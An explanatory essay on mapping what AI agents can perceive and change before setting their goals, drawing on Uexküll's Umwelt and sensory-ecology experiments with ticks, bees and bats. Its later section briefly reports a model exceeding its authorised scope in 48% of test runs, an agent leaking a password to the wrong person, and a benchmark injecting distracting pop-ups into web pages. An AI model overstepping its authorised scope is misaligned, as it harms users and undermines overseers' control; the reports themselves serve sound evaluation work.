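# Mapping what an AI agent can perceive and affect before specifying its goals

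## What is an agent's perceptual world, and why would it matter for setting goals?

An agent's perceptual world is the part of its surroundings that it can detect. Its effector world is the part that it can change. Both terms come from the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), who called the two together an animal's *Umwelt*, the everyday German word for environment. Roboticists borrowed the idea in the 1990s, and a few researchers now apply it to AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. People usually give these agents goals in ordinary language, and such a goal can easily mention something that the agent cannot detect or change.

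### The tick

*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (Uexküll, 1934) begins with the female tick. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her skin has a general sensitivity to light that guides her up. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. Then she lets go and falls. If she lands on something cold, she has missed, and she climbs back up. If she lands on a mammal, she crawls through the hair until she finds bare, warm skin, bores in and drinks.

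On Uexküll's account, the tick responds only to the mammal's smell, the touch of its hair and its warmth, so a deer's colour, shape and way of walking make no difference to it. In another translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he describes the Umwelt as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and adds that these surroundings are nothing other than the human environment. A biologist who lists what a tick misses is therefore comparing the tick's world with his own, and some things in the tick's world may be missing from his.

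Uexküll called the way the two worlds fit together the function-circle. An animal responds to a stimulus, the response changes something outside the animal, and that change alters which stimuli reach it next. The tick completes this circle three times. A smell makes her fall, which brings her into contact with hair. The touch of hair sets her crawling, which brings her to bare skin. The skin's warmth then makes her stop crawling and start boring. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2016) defines the Umwelt mathematically and identifies this circle with what researchers on embodied cognition call the sensorimotor loop. It also points out that a list of what the sensors register at one instant is incomplete, because an agent can make some distinctions only by acting and registering what follows. The tick, for example, has no information about hair while she is still on the twig.

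Experimenters also offered ticks liquids other than blood behind artificial membranes, and the ticks drank any liquid at the right temperature. Warmth served as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted. It is an excellent proxy in a forest, where warm liquid under a skin is nearly always blood. It failed in the laboratory because the experimenters supplied warm liquids that weren't blood.

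Biologists have learned more about ticks since Uexküll wrote about them in 1934. Long, Maskell and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*, accept that butyric acid attracts female ticks of the genus *Ixodes*, but also list carbon dioxide, other odours, body heat, infrared radiation and vibration among the cues that waiting ticks use. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, showed that two species can locate a human from several metres away by radiant heat, so these ticks can sense a host's warmth before they land on it. Uexküll concluded from the membrane experiments that ticks have no sense of taste, but the neuroscientist Carola Städele, in The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks*, says that they have taste receptors. She also reports that carbon dioxide made the ticks in her laboratory wave their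 forelegs but stay where they were, so she considers it an activator rather than an attractant. Long and colleagues describe ticks as attracted to it, so the question looks unsettled.

So Uexküll's list, the most famous description of an Umwelt in the literature, was too short and probably wrong about taste. The concept is still useful enough despite these mistakes, and *A new data-driven paradigm for the study of avian migratory navigation* still divides a migrating bird's Umwelt into the cues it can sense and the movements it makes in response. But any description of an Umwelt is a hypothesis that laboratory and field tests can overturn.

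### From robots to tool-using agents

Rodney Brooks, who was building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the idea into robotics in 1991. His paper "Intelligence without representation" uses *Merkwelt*, Uexküll's word for the perceptual world, to mean the world as it reaches a program. Brooks objected that researchers gave their programs tidy facts, such as that a person can sit or stand on a chair, and so had already done the hard part of deciding what mattered in a real scene. He gave two reasons for distrusting this practice. Robots have sensors quite unlike human ones, so each kind of robot will have its own Merkwelt. And the Merkwelt that researchers supplied came from introspection, which may be a poor guide even to how people perceive. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted in Feiten's *Mind After Uexküll* (2020), found a "striking" similarity between the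 tick's world and the working world of Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected drink cans.

A *tool-using agent* is a language model that works towards a task by calling software tools in a loop and reading what they return. The model takes in only text, and often images, and produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, controls what reaches the model, which tools it has and when it stops. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, tools, context management and guardrails as parts of the harness, though *Agent Harness in 2026* (2026) found no definition that all vendors follow. A *tool* is an operation that the model can request by name, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. An *observation* is whatever the harness passes to the model, and an *action* is whatever the model outputs for the harness to carry out. The tools serve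 as both sensors and actuators, so this setup fits the usual textbook definition of an *agent*, quoted in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025), as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators.

In a simulation, an agent's perceptual and effector worlds can be small enough to write down. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes language-model agents that live in a two-dimensional grid world. At every step, each agent receives a prompt listing the things and beings it can perceive, messages from beings within its field of view, its energy level, the time left in its life and the actions it may take. The prompt contains the agent's perceptual world and describes most of its effector world.

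Agents that work on real computers seldom come with such a complete list. Their documentation describes an *interface*, the inputs and tools that the designers meant to provide. Their *reach* is what they can actually find out or change through that interface, and it can be larger or smaller than the documentation suggests. A command line may be listed as a single tool, but it has an enormous number of possible effects. An agent that reads a web page as source code receives text that a person viewing the page in a browser doesn't see. Even an agent with only a chat window has an effector world, because people act on what it writes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has a separate category for agents that affect the world only through human intermediaries.

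*Agent Harness Engineering* reports that one team moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 by changing only the harness. The improvement could have come from clearer prompts rather than better access, so it doesn't prove that the agent perceived more. Still, it is a good reason to consider the reach of a model and its harness together, since what the model can see depends on the harness.

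*Situating AI Agents in their World* (Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa, 2025) applies Uexküll's idea to language-model agents, but its purpose is to stop confidential information from leaking. Each agent perceives only one "aspect" of a shared environment, and agents communicate mainly by changing that environment. An agent can hardly leak information it never received. The designers set these limits deliberately, whereas someone mapping an existing agent is mostly looking for limits that nobody planned or documented.

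### Whether any of this requires experience

Uexküll would have objected to the last few paragraphs, because for him an Umwelt was something that a living subject experiences. He wrote that anyone who takes living things for mere machines should abandon hope of glimpsing their worlds. Feiten distinguishes a thinner use of the word, meaning the set of physical features that a creature's body allows it to perceive and act on, from a fuller use, meaning the world as the creature experiences it. Feiten thinks that only the fuller use is faithful to Uexküll, and complains that most later writers have adopted the thinner one. Among them is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats the Umwelt as an "engineering" concept and compares it to the kinds of situation that a bank of lifts has to distinguish. Clark holds that a simple robot could have an Umwelt without experiencing anything. *Does a robot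 have an Umwelt?* disagrees, arguing that artificial systems are only partly situated in the world because they do not, in the full sense, experience an Umwelt.

Much of this dispute is about how the word should be used. Both sides could agree on what a given robot detects. The thinner sense is enough for setting goals, because people can test from outside whether an agent can tell a paid invoice from an unpaid one, whatever the truth about its inner life. Uexküll worked in much the same way on specific cases. He recorded only that the tick responds to butyric acid and declined to ask how the acid smells to it. Ay and Löhr also say explicitly that the distinctions in their theory imply no conscious experience.

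### What a goal refers to

A *goal specification* is whatever designers give an agent to define what counts as success. It can be a reward, which is a number that a program computes from the agent's behaviour and that training pushes up; a written instruction, such as a request in the prompt; a test that a program runs on the finished work; or a set of general written principles for how to behave across many tasks. With an instruction or a principle, the agent has to connect the words to what it observes. With a reward or a test, part of that problem moves to the program that does the measuring, which also has a perceptual world, often a very narrow one.

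Suppose a clinic tells an agent to make sure that no patient waits too long. The agent can read the appointments calendar and send messages, but it gets no information from the waiting room, so it can't distinguish a patient who waits there for two hours from one who is seen immediately. It also can't add a doctor to the rota. This is a *gap of access*, meaning that the agent cannot see something the goal mentions or cannot do something the goal requires. It will have to use a proxy from the calendar, perhaps the number of days between a request and an appointment. That number can improve even while waits in the waiting room get longer.

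*How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt* (Bueno-Guerra, 2018) uses an old cartoon to warn researchers who test animals about the effector half of this gap. In the cartoon, an examiner tells seven animals, including a monkey, an elephant and a fish, that to be fair they must all take the same exam, which is to climb a tree.

Suppose the clinic then installs a check-in desk that records when each patient arrives and when each consultation starts. The agent now receives the facts it was missing, but it might still count two minutes with the receptionist as the start of a consultation. Everyone who helped write the goal would disagree. This is a *gap of concepts*, in which the agent receives the information it needs but classifies it differently than they do.

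Bueno-Guerra and her colleagues showed chimpanzees a "bad" experimenter, who came into a room and hit somebody, and a "good" one, who broke up the fight and consoled the victim. The group as a whole had no consistent preference, but young males kept choosing the bad experimenter. She suggests they may have seen a strong individual who would make a useful ally in future fights. This explanation came after the fact, and the team had not yet published the data, so it may be wrong. But the example shows how an experimenter's categories can fail to match the subject's even when both have watched the same scene.

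The two gaps need different fixes. Designers can often close a gap of access by adding a tool or by rewriting the goal to mention only what the agent can detect and change, but more data may not help with a gap of concepts. The two can look the same to someone watching the agent's behavior. Uexküll saw ticks drink any warm liquid and inferred that they could not taste the difference. If Städele is right about the receptors, ticks might taste some difference and drink anyway.

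The claim to be tested is that a goal written in human terms may refer to things an agent cannot detect or change, and that people should therefore establish what the agent can detect and change before they write the goal. The first part is hard to dispute, but it is much more doubtful that the recommendation follows from it. The recommendation would gain support if designers who mapped these limits first had fewer cases of *goal misspecification* (a difference between the goal given to an agent and what its designers wanted) than designers who wrote the goal first and corrected it as problems appeared.

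There are decent reasons to expect otherwise. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and unlike a tick it can sometimes report that it lacks the information a task needs, or look for it. A map of an agent's reach could also become outdated as the agent improves. Anthropic warns that this happens to the assumptions that harnesses encode about what its model Claude can't do alone. And it isn't obvious that anyone can draw the map without a goal in mind, because the list of things an agent might fail to detect is endless. Uexküll didn't have this problem because he already knew what a tick needs, and he picked out butyric acid because it mattered to the tick's survival.

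## How do biologists work out what an animal can perceive and do?

Biologists usually start from something the animal needs, as Uexküll did with the tick. Before the First World War, many of them thought bees were completely colour-blind. In his Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee*, Karl von Frisch (1973) recalled that he couldn't believe this, because he saw no reason for flowers to be so bright unless the insects that visit them can see colour. That gave him good reason to suspect that bees see colour, but he still had to show it.

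Researchers in *sensory ecology*, the study of how animals get information from their surroundings and use it, have five main ways to test a suspicion like this. They measure the signals present where the animal lives, record what its receptors respond to, train it to tell two things apart, block one of its senses to see which behaviour fails, and test it in the wild. Any of these methods can mislead researchers when used alone.

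### Measuring signals and recording from receptors

An animal can't perceive a signal that isn't there, so it makes sense to start by using instruments to measure which signals are present. Researchers tend to skip this step when people can't perceive the signal. In many learning experiments, bees get sugar water for a right choice and bitter quinine solution for a wrong one. The drops look identical to a human, but quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see, so a bee might choose correctly by looking at the drops instead of solving the problem. In *Through an animal's eye*, Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues (2024) found 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks. None of them mentioned this possibility, and only two described the lighting and background in enough detail for anyone to check it.

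The quinine's tint may not have mattered. In control experiments by other teams, bees didn't learn to avoid targets marked only by a drop of quinine, though Brebner and colleagues suspect that the background in those experiments also absorbed ultraviolet and so hid the tint. Screens raise a similar worry. An ordinary monitor redraws its picture 60 times a second, too fast for people to notice, but a honeybee can detect flicker up to about 200 times a second, so it sees even a fast gaming monitor flicker.

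A spectrophotometer measures how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects, so it could have shown what signals the quinine drops gave off, but not whether the bees noticed them. To find that out, physiologists look first at the receptors, the cells that turn light, sound or chemicals into electrical signals. They push a fine electrode into a single cell in a bee's eye, shine light of different wavelengths on it and record how strongly the cell responds. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) lists three types of light receptor, which are most sensitive at 344 nanometres (ultraviolet), 436 (blue) and 544 (green).

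Recordings like these are good for ruling out signals an animal might detect, because it can't detect a signal if none of its receptors respond to it. *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor* describes a spider whose red markings differ between the sexes, although its eyes have no receptor for red. Other spiders of its species therefore don't see the markings as red the way people do.

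Receptors are a poorer guide to what an animal does perceive, because its brain may not use everything they supply. Honeybees use all three of their receptor types to see colour, but Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues note that some other animals have types that play no part in colour vision. One receptor type can also serve more than one purpose. Bees use the green type to see colour and also rely mainly on it to judge brightness, so a biologist can't tell from the recordings alone whether a bee that flies to a green leaf is responding to its colour or its brightness.

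### Von Frisch's bees among the greys

The ophthalmologist Carl von Hess had what looked like strong evidence that bees are colour-blind. He shut bees straight from the hive in a container, where they ran towards light, and let them choose between two lit surfaces. From their choices he worked out how bright each colour looked to them. Yellow-green to green looked brightest to the bees, and the red end of the spectrum looked dark, as they do to a person with no colour vision.

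von Frisch (1919), in *Zur Streitfrage nach dem Farbensinn der Bienen* ("On the dispute about the colour sense of bees"), objected that this didn't follow. To be colour-blind is to tell colours apart only by their brightness. Colour-blind people also happen to find yellow-green the brightest, but an animal could share that peculiarity and still see colour.

In his own test, he reasoned that a blue paper would look the same to a colour-blind bee as some shade of grey. He didn't know which shade, so he used a series of greys from white to black, in steps small enough that one was bound to match. A bee that could still find the blue paper would have to be using something other than brightness.

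Karl von Frisch laid out a blue paper among grey ones in a chequerboard, using 30 shades of grey at first and 15 later, and put a dish of sugar water on the blue paper. Bees from a nearby hive fed there. Menzel and Daumer (2025), in *Karl von Frisch*, describe how he then tested the bees by removing the sugar water, replacing all the papers with new ones and rearranging them. The bees could no longer rely on the smell of the food, scent left by earlier visitors or the paper's position. Bees trained to blue chose it in all 15 tests with the full grey series, and bees trained to yellow chose yellow in all seven of their tests.

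Blue paper might have had a smell too faint for people to notice, so von Frisch repeated the tests with a sheet of glass over all the papers. In some trials he trained the bees on bare paper and added the glass only just before the test. This should have confused them if they had been following a smell, but they did as well as before.

In 1914 he showed a version of the experiment to a meeting of zoologists in Freiburg. He used one blue paper and one grey paper from a set that a totally colour-blind man had matched for brightness, and covered both with glass. The bees gathered over the blue and ignored the grey. He then slid the glass sideways until the whole cluster was over the grey, and the bees dispersed and gathered again over the blue. This was a good control because sliding the glass moved the other bees and any scent they had left on it to the grey paper, so neither could explain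 the return to the blue.

He had good reason to worry that the bees would follow one another. In five tests he gave blue-trained bees the greys with a yellow or a green but no blue, and a crowd still formed every time, twice on a light grey and once each on a dark grey, a middle grey and a green. A few bees had settled there and the rest had joined them. Someone who ran only the test in which they gathered on dark grey might have wrongly concluded that blue-trained bees prefer that colour.

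The bees failed some tests too. They confused red with black and a certain blue-green with grey, and they mixed up blue, violet and purple. But failure is weaker evidence than success. Von Frisch couldn't train bees to recognize one middle grey, but he did not conclude that bees are blind to differences in brightness. They had to remember a single grey among many nearly identical ones, and von Hess's untrained bees had reacted to much smaller differences.

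So the two men's results were compatible. Von Hess's bees were flying toward the light and showed no preference between a blue and a grey of equal brightness. Von Frisch's bees were looking for food and chose the blue every time. Presumably all of them could detect the colour, but only those looking for food used it.

Training bees to visit a coloured object is much weaker evidence of colour vision if they aren't also tested with greys. In 1910 the American zoologist Charles Henry Turner trained bees to collect honey from red cardboard discs, cones and boxes, and some later writers have credited him with discovering bee colour vision. Giurfa, Giurfa de Brito and colleagues admire his work but reject that claim in *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* (2021). Bees probably don't see red as a colour, so Turner's bees may have been looking for something dark. Smell also affected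 them, since they flew up to the cardboard but turned away if it didn't smell of honey.

*How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* still disputes von Frisch's conclusion that bees see colour, and sides with von Hess. It cites von Hess's experiments behind glass, in which bees trained to yellow could not tell it from other colours. Von Frisch had already encountered similar failures, and remarked drily that von Hess had succeeded in finding yet another arrangement in which colour training doesn't work. Von Frisch's own bees had passed colour tests behind glass and in public, which is hard to explain if bees cannot see colour.

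Later work further weakens the objection. In 1956 Karl Daumer mixed lights of different wavelengths until bees could no longer tell the mixture from a single intermediate colour, much as people can't tell a mixture of red and green light from yellow. He concluded that bee vision has three primary colours, in the short, middle and long parts of the bees' spectrum. Eight years later other researchers recorded from the bee's eye with electrodes and found three types of receptor, each most sensitive in one of the same three regions. These recordings strongly confirm Daumer's conclusion because they didn't depend on training the bees.

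The grey papers could not reveal that bees see a kind of light von Frisch hadn't thought to test. Alfred Kühn showed only in the 1920s that bees see ultraviolet. Biologists still use von Frisch's method, and *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee, Apis dorsata* reports two versions of it, in which bees look for the trained colour either among greys or among other colours. Modern experimenters also take more precautions. In *Does Fine Color Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees Change Mushroom-Body Calyx Neuroarchitecture?*, they put coloured cards on a rotating screen so that bees couldn't learn their places, swapped the hangers in case bees had scent-marked them, and measured the light each card reflected.

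### How small a difference can an animal detect?

Once an animal has learned to pick out a colour, researchers can make the alternatives more and more like it until the animal starts to make mistakes. The smallest difference it detects at a set rate is its *threshold*. Testing every pair of colours this way would take too long, so biologists often estimate thresholds from the animal's receptors. *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* (Clark, Santer and Brebner, 2017) explains the usual method, a model that Vorobyev and Osorio published in 1998. An animal sees colour by comparing the responses of different types of receptor, and small random variations in those responses, called *noise*, limit how fine the comparison can be.

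For an animal with two receptor types, the distance between two colours is

dS = |df1 − df2| / √(e1² + e2²)

Here df1 is the logarithm of the ratio between the type 1 receptors' responses to the two colours, and df2 is the same quantity for type 2. The noise levels in the two types are e1 and e2, respectively. The threshold for telling the colours apart is a distance of about 1.

The subtraction removes differences in brightness. If two papers differ only in brightness, both types of receptor respond more strongly to the brighter one by the same proportion, so df1 equals df2 and the distance is zero. The denominator adds the squares of the two types' noise because each varies independently of the other. An eye with more receptors of one type averages out more of their noise, so e for that type is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

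Suppose e1 and e2 are both 0.05, which makes the denominator 0.071. Suppose also that df1 is 0.10 and df2 is 0.02, so one colour excites the type 1 receptors about 10% more than the other colour does, and the type 2 receptors about 2% more. Then dS is 0.08 divided by 0.071, or 1.13, and the animal can just tell the colours apart. If df2 is 0.06 instead, the type 2 receptors respond more strongly to the change in colour, but dS drops to 0.57 and the animal can no longer see a difference in colour.

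To people, a tiger's orange coat stands out against green grass because they have a separate receptor type for the red end of the spectrum. The tiger's hoofed prey lack this receptor, and Brebner and colleagues describe the tiger as grass-coloured to these animals.

The answer depends heavily on the noise. If both noise values in the example were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the distance of 1.13 would fall to 0.94, just below the threshold. Biologists rarely know the noise this precisely. The calculations in *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor* use the honeybee's figure of 0.074, because nobody had measured the noise of a single light receptor in any other invertebrate.

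The threshold isn't always 1, either. *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* reports thresholds from about 1.3 to 5.8 for strong greens and blues, depending on how the colour changed. For one kind of change from blue, no fish reached the threshold even when the model put the two colours 4.6 apart. In chickens, thresholds fit a constant level of relative noise from bright light down to about early dusk, but not in dimmer light.

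*Colour thresholds in a coral reef fish* also notes that the model covers only colour, not brightness. A deer that can't see a tiger's colour may still notice a dark stripe or a movement.

Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, asked whether biologists could map an animal's perceptual world so that the distance between two colours or two scents would predict how similar the animal finds them. The reef fish suggest that such a colour map would need a different scale in different places.

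### Blocking a sense

Training shows what an animal can detect when its food depends on doing so. To find out what the animal relies on in ordinary life, researchers can take away one of its senses. Von Frisch did this in studying the waggle dance, which a returning bee uses to tell others in the hive where she has found food. She runs on the upright comb while wagging her body, and the angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. The run lasts longer when the food is farther away, from about half a second for 200 metres to about four seconds for 4,500 metres.

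A group of American biologists under Adrian Wenner accepted that the dance contains this information but argued that the other bees ignore it and find the food by smell. Von Frisch answered with a hive whose bees were feeding 230 metres away. He turned the hive on its side so that the comb lay flat, and screened off the sky. The dancers had neither gravity nor the sky to guide them and danced in all directions. New bees flew out to scented plates on every side. He then set the hive upright again. Within ten minutes the new bees were heading towards the feeding place, and none arrived at the plates in the other three directions. The scents outside had not changed, so the dances must have directed the new bees.

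Blocking a sense can also mislead, because an animal may have another source of information. Bees dancing on a flat comb can point straight at the food if they see the sun. Von Frisch put a roof over such a hive to keep it cool, which hid the sun, but the bees usually went on dancing correctly. He considered heat rays and penetrating radiation as explanations before he noticed that a patch of blue sky was enough, and that the dances went wrong when clouds covered it.

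Light from a blue sky is polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, which depends on where the sun is. Von Frisch placed a polarising sheet between the bees and the sky. When he turned the sheet, the bees' dances turned by a corresponding angle. This is better evidence than blocking a sense and seeing the animal fail a task. An animal may fail because the experimenter has upset it, but confusion is unlikely to make bees turn their dances by the right angle.

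At certain hours, bees' dances on the upright comb pointed markedly to the left or right of the food. These errors followed the same pattern every day. Von Frisch's colleague Martin Lindauer and Lindauer's student H. Martin found that screening out the Earth's magnetic field eliminated the errors. So bees can detect the field, but in 1973 von Frisch knew of no sign that they use it to find their way across country.

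### Acting in order to perceive

Bats make the signals they perceive. In experiments published in 1941, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos flew bats through a row of hanging wires. The bats avoided the wires well with their eyes covered, but kept hitting them when the experimenters plugged their ears or tied their mouths shut. A bat with its mouth tied can still hear, but without its own ultrasonic calls there are no echoes to hear. Menzel and Daumer credit Sven Dijkgraaf, a student of von Frisch's, with discovering this *echolocation* independently.

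Ay and Löhr's point that some distinctions become available only through action applies to echolocating bats, which locate objects by the echoes of their own calls. A survey of the habitat alone would miss these echoes. Even if a researcher recorded every sound in a room before releasing a bat, the recording would not include the echoes the bat relies on most to navigate in the dark.

Biologists usually start studying what an animal can do by watching it and compiling an *ethogram*, a list of the actions its species performs. Closely related species can differ in their abilities. Lindauer studied a small Indian honeybee, *Apis florea*, which dances on the flat top of its comb. When he forced these bees onto the upright side, their dances lost all direction. *Apis florea* apparently can't convert an angle to the sun into an angle to the vertical, as the European honeybee can.

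If a test requires an action that an animal performs poorly, the experimenter may underestimate the animal's intelligence. Bueno-Guerra and Amici (2018), in *The Concept of Umwelt in Experimental Animal Cognition*, advise researchers to ask only for actions in the species' natural repertoire, even if that makes species harder to compare. *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt* describes some good solutions. Tortoises chose between two pictures by touching a screen with their noses, and honeybees showed which of two tasks they preferred by flying into one tunnel or another.

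### Testing in the wild

Early one autumn morning in 1949, von Frisch closed the entrance of a hive beside an Austrian lake and moved it five kilometres to flat meadows its bees had never seen. The previous afternoon, 29 marked bees had been feeding 200 metres west of the hive. He put out dishes with the same scent 200 metres away in each of the four compass directions and opened the entrance. Within three hours, 27 of the marked bees had found a dish, and 20 of those had gone to the western one. He caught each bee as it arrived, so none could return to the hive and tell the others.

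The bees had no familiar landmarks, and the sun, which had been low in the west during their last flights, was now in the southeast. They must have allowed for its movement, which means they had some sense of the time. A laboratory test with a fixed lamp would never have shown this. But field results can be hard to interpret. Seven of the 27 bees went elsewhere, five of them south, and the experiment can't explain why.

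Field tests matter partly because animals don't always treat a laboratory stimulus like the real thing. Brebner and colleagues cite a study in which Australian native bees preferred native flowers outdoors and non-native ones in the laboratory. Zebrafish were frightened by a robotic copy of a predator but not by an animation of it. A researcher who tested only the animation might have concluded that zebrafish don't recognise the predator.

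### What people tend to overlook

*Von Uexküll Revisited* (Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen, 2019) argues that biologists now readily accept that animals sense things people can't, but are worse at noticing when an animal doesn't detect something obvious to people. It describes three mistakes researchers make. They assume without testing that an animal perceives a signal as people do or as instruments record it. They give too much weight to signals that seem complex or vivid to people. And they assume that animals sort what they sense into the same categories scientists use.

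The bullfighter's cape is an example of the vividness mistake. Bulls can't see red and charge for other reasons, though people long believed that the colour enraged them. Similarly, the colour that makes a tiger conspicuous to people doesn't help a deer spot it. Mosquito-eating jumping spiders illustrate the mistake about categories. An inexperienced spider will pounce on a stick drawing of a mosquito even after someone has pulled the lines apart, as long as they keep their angles, whereas a person sees only a heap of sticks.

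Caves and colleagues may give researchers too much credit for taking account of senses that animals have and people lack. The 22 quinine papers appeared when every bee researcher knew about ultraviolet. By 1911 there was strong evidence that smell might matter to birds, but textbooks went on saying for decades that most birds have a poor sense of smell. Researchers seem to accept in principle that animals have these extra senses, and then forget it when they set up an experiment.

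### Rules for an unfamiliar subject

Some of the rules biologists have learned from this work also apply to subjects that have no eyes or ears, or aren't animals at all. One is to test whether the subject can tell two things apart. An experimenter can find out whether a bee distinguishes a particular blue from a particular grey, but can't completely answer the question of what a bee sees. The two things should differ in as few other ways as possible, and a success is stronger evidence about what the subject can perceive than a failure.

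It also helps to distinguish what an animal can detect from what it uses, because an animal may ignore a signal it can detect. To show that an animal can detect a difference, the experimenter has to make the difference matter to it, usually with food. Showing that the animal uses the difference involves changing the signal under ordinary conditions and checking whether the animal's behaviour changes too.

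Animals may also respond to cues that the experimenter never meant to give. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly tensed slightly as the tapping began and relaxed when it reached the right number. Hans couldn't add, but he noticed them relax and stopped tapping. Researchers can prevent this by having somebody who doesn't know the answer run the test. When the unwanted cue is a smell, they can mask it, as one team did by putting a strong scent of food on both of the cups its birds had to choose between.

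Anatomy alone is not enough to establish what an animal can perceive. Fish ears lack the hearing mechanism of other vertebrates, and Otto Körner, who ran the ear clinic in Rostock, was sure that fish are deaf. He had an opera singer perform for a dwarf catfish, and it didn't react. Menzel and Daumer describe how von Frisch then got his own catfish, named it Xaverl and whistled every time before he fed it. He invited Körner to watch and whistled softly from a corner of the room, and Xaverl came out of his tube to look for food. "Truly, he can hear," said Körner. The first catfish's lack of reaction had not shown that it was deaf, because singing had never meant anything to it.

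## What can a tool-using AI agent observe and change, and how can that be tested?

Researchers can record what reaches an AI agent more completely than what reaches a bee's brain, because a harness can save all the text and images it passes to the model, along with every tool call the model returns. They can also restart the same agent from the same point many times. However, the log omits facts about the world that never reached the model and changes the agent made that no tool reported.

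A customer-support agent at an online kettle shop, for example, might have four tools, which let it read tickets (each a customer's complaint and the messages about it), message customers, issue refunds and close tickets.

### From the world to the model

Suppose a courier leaves a kettle outside a customer's door in the rain. The courier's scanner records the time and a code for "delivered", but it has no code for "wet". The courier company's database stores the code, and the shop's system copies it into the ticket the customer opens that evening. Nobody can tell from that record that it was raining, though the customer may mention it.

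The agent then calls its ticket-reading tool, which returns only some fields of the ticket. A programmer chose those fields, perhaps years before the shop considered using an agent. Harnesses also commonly cut off long outputs, drop the oldest messages or replace a long history with a summary, and any of these can remove the one sentence about the rain. Whatever remains goes into the *context window*, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take in at once.

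Even then, a program splits the text into *tokens*, which are often words or pieces of words, before the model receives it. Many models take in an image as a grid of small square patches. If the customer attaches a photo of the kettle's serial number, the harness may shrink it until the digits are illegible. Someone who opens the original photo while checking the log could easily conclude that the agent could read the number.

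The agent can sometimes recover lost information from another source. For example, it can act to get a new observation by asking the customer whether the kettle got wet.

Time is easy to forget when listing what an agent can perceive, because people always have a rough sense of it. A model has no clock, so unless the harness supplies the date and time, the agent gets the same text whether a customer has waited two minutes or two days. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a program searched for better harnesses for a command-line agent. In each of the last three rounds, the program tried changing or removing a time reminder, or adding checks tied to elapsed time, and none of these versions beat the harness it already had. This is weak evidence that reminders don't help, because the scores measured task performance, and few of the tasks may have depended on time.

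The format of a web page matters too. The harness can send the model a screenshot or an *accessibility tree*, the text outline of buttons, boxes and headings that browsers also supply to blind people's screen readers. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) put advertisements, surveys and notifications into accessibility trees, and most models went wrong in about 2% of cases or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at 15%. Earlier studies that used screenshots had found agents easy to distract with pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text format helps, which is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. A text outline can also lose information. For example, it may list a button without making clear that a pop-up is covering it, which a screenshot would show.

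### From the model to the world

The model's outputs pass through layers as well. To issue a refund, the support agent must write a request in the format set by the tool's *schema*, perhaps with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. If the schema has no field for a date, the agent can't schedule half the refund for next month. The harness sends the request with the agent's *credentials*, the passwords or keys that other systems use to determine what it may do. The payment system can still reject the request if, for example, the amount is over a limit.

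A small error in the first step can have a large effect at the end. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open its conversation with Mark Johnson, but it wrote the click command in the wrong form, so the page still showed Mike's conversation. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

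An agent that can access a network and run code can take many more actions than its list of tools shows. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model playing puzzle games in a setup where it could run its own programs. For one maze game, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what it observed. The model created these programs during the run, so nobody could have listed them in advance.

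An agent may also be able to do things that its instructions don't authorise. After an incident in 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is an improvement in behaviour, and it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was unable to reach what GPT-5.6 Sol reached. A map of an agent's effector world has to include actions that the agent can take but usually doesn't.

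The support agent also acts through people. It has no tool for moving parcels, but it can tell a customer to post a kettle back, and a parcel will probably arrive at the warehouse a few days later. If it promises to pay the postage, the shop may have to honour the promise. Some effects of its actions never show up in a ticket. For instance, a large refund might trigger a fraud check on the customer's account. A change that the agent causes but can't detect is an *unperceived effect*.

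### One model in two harnesses

Most of the layers between the model and the world belong to the harness or to systems beyond it. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, show how much difference the harness can make with the same model. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

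GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using images alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

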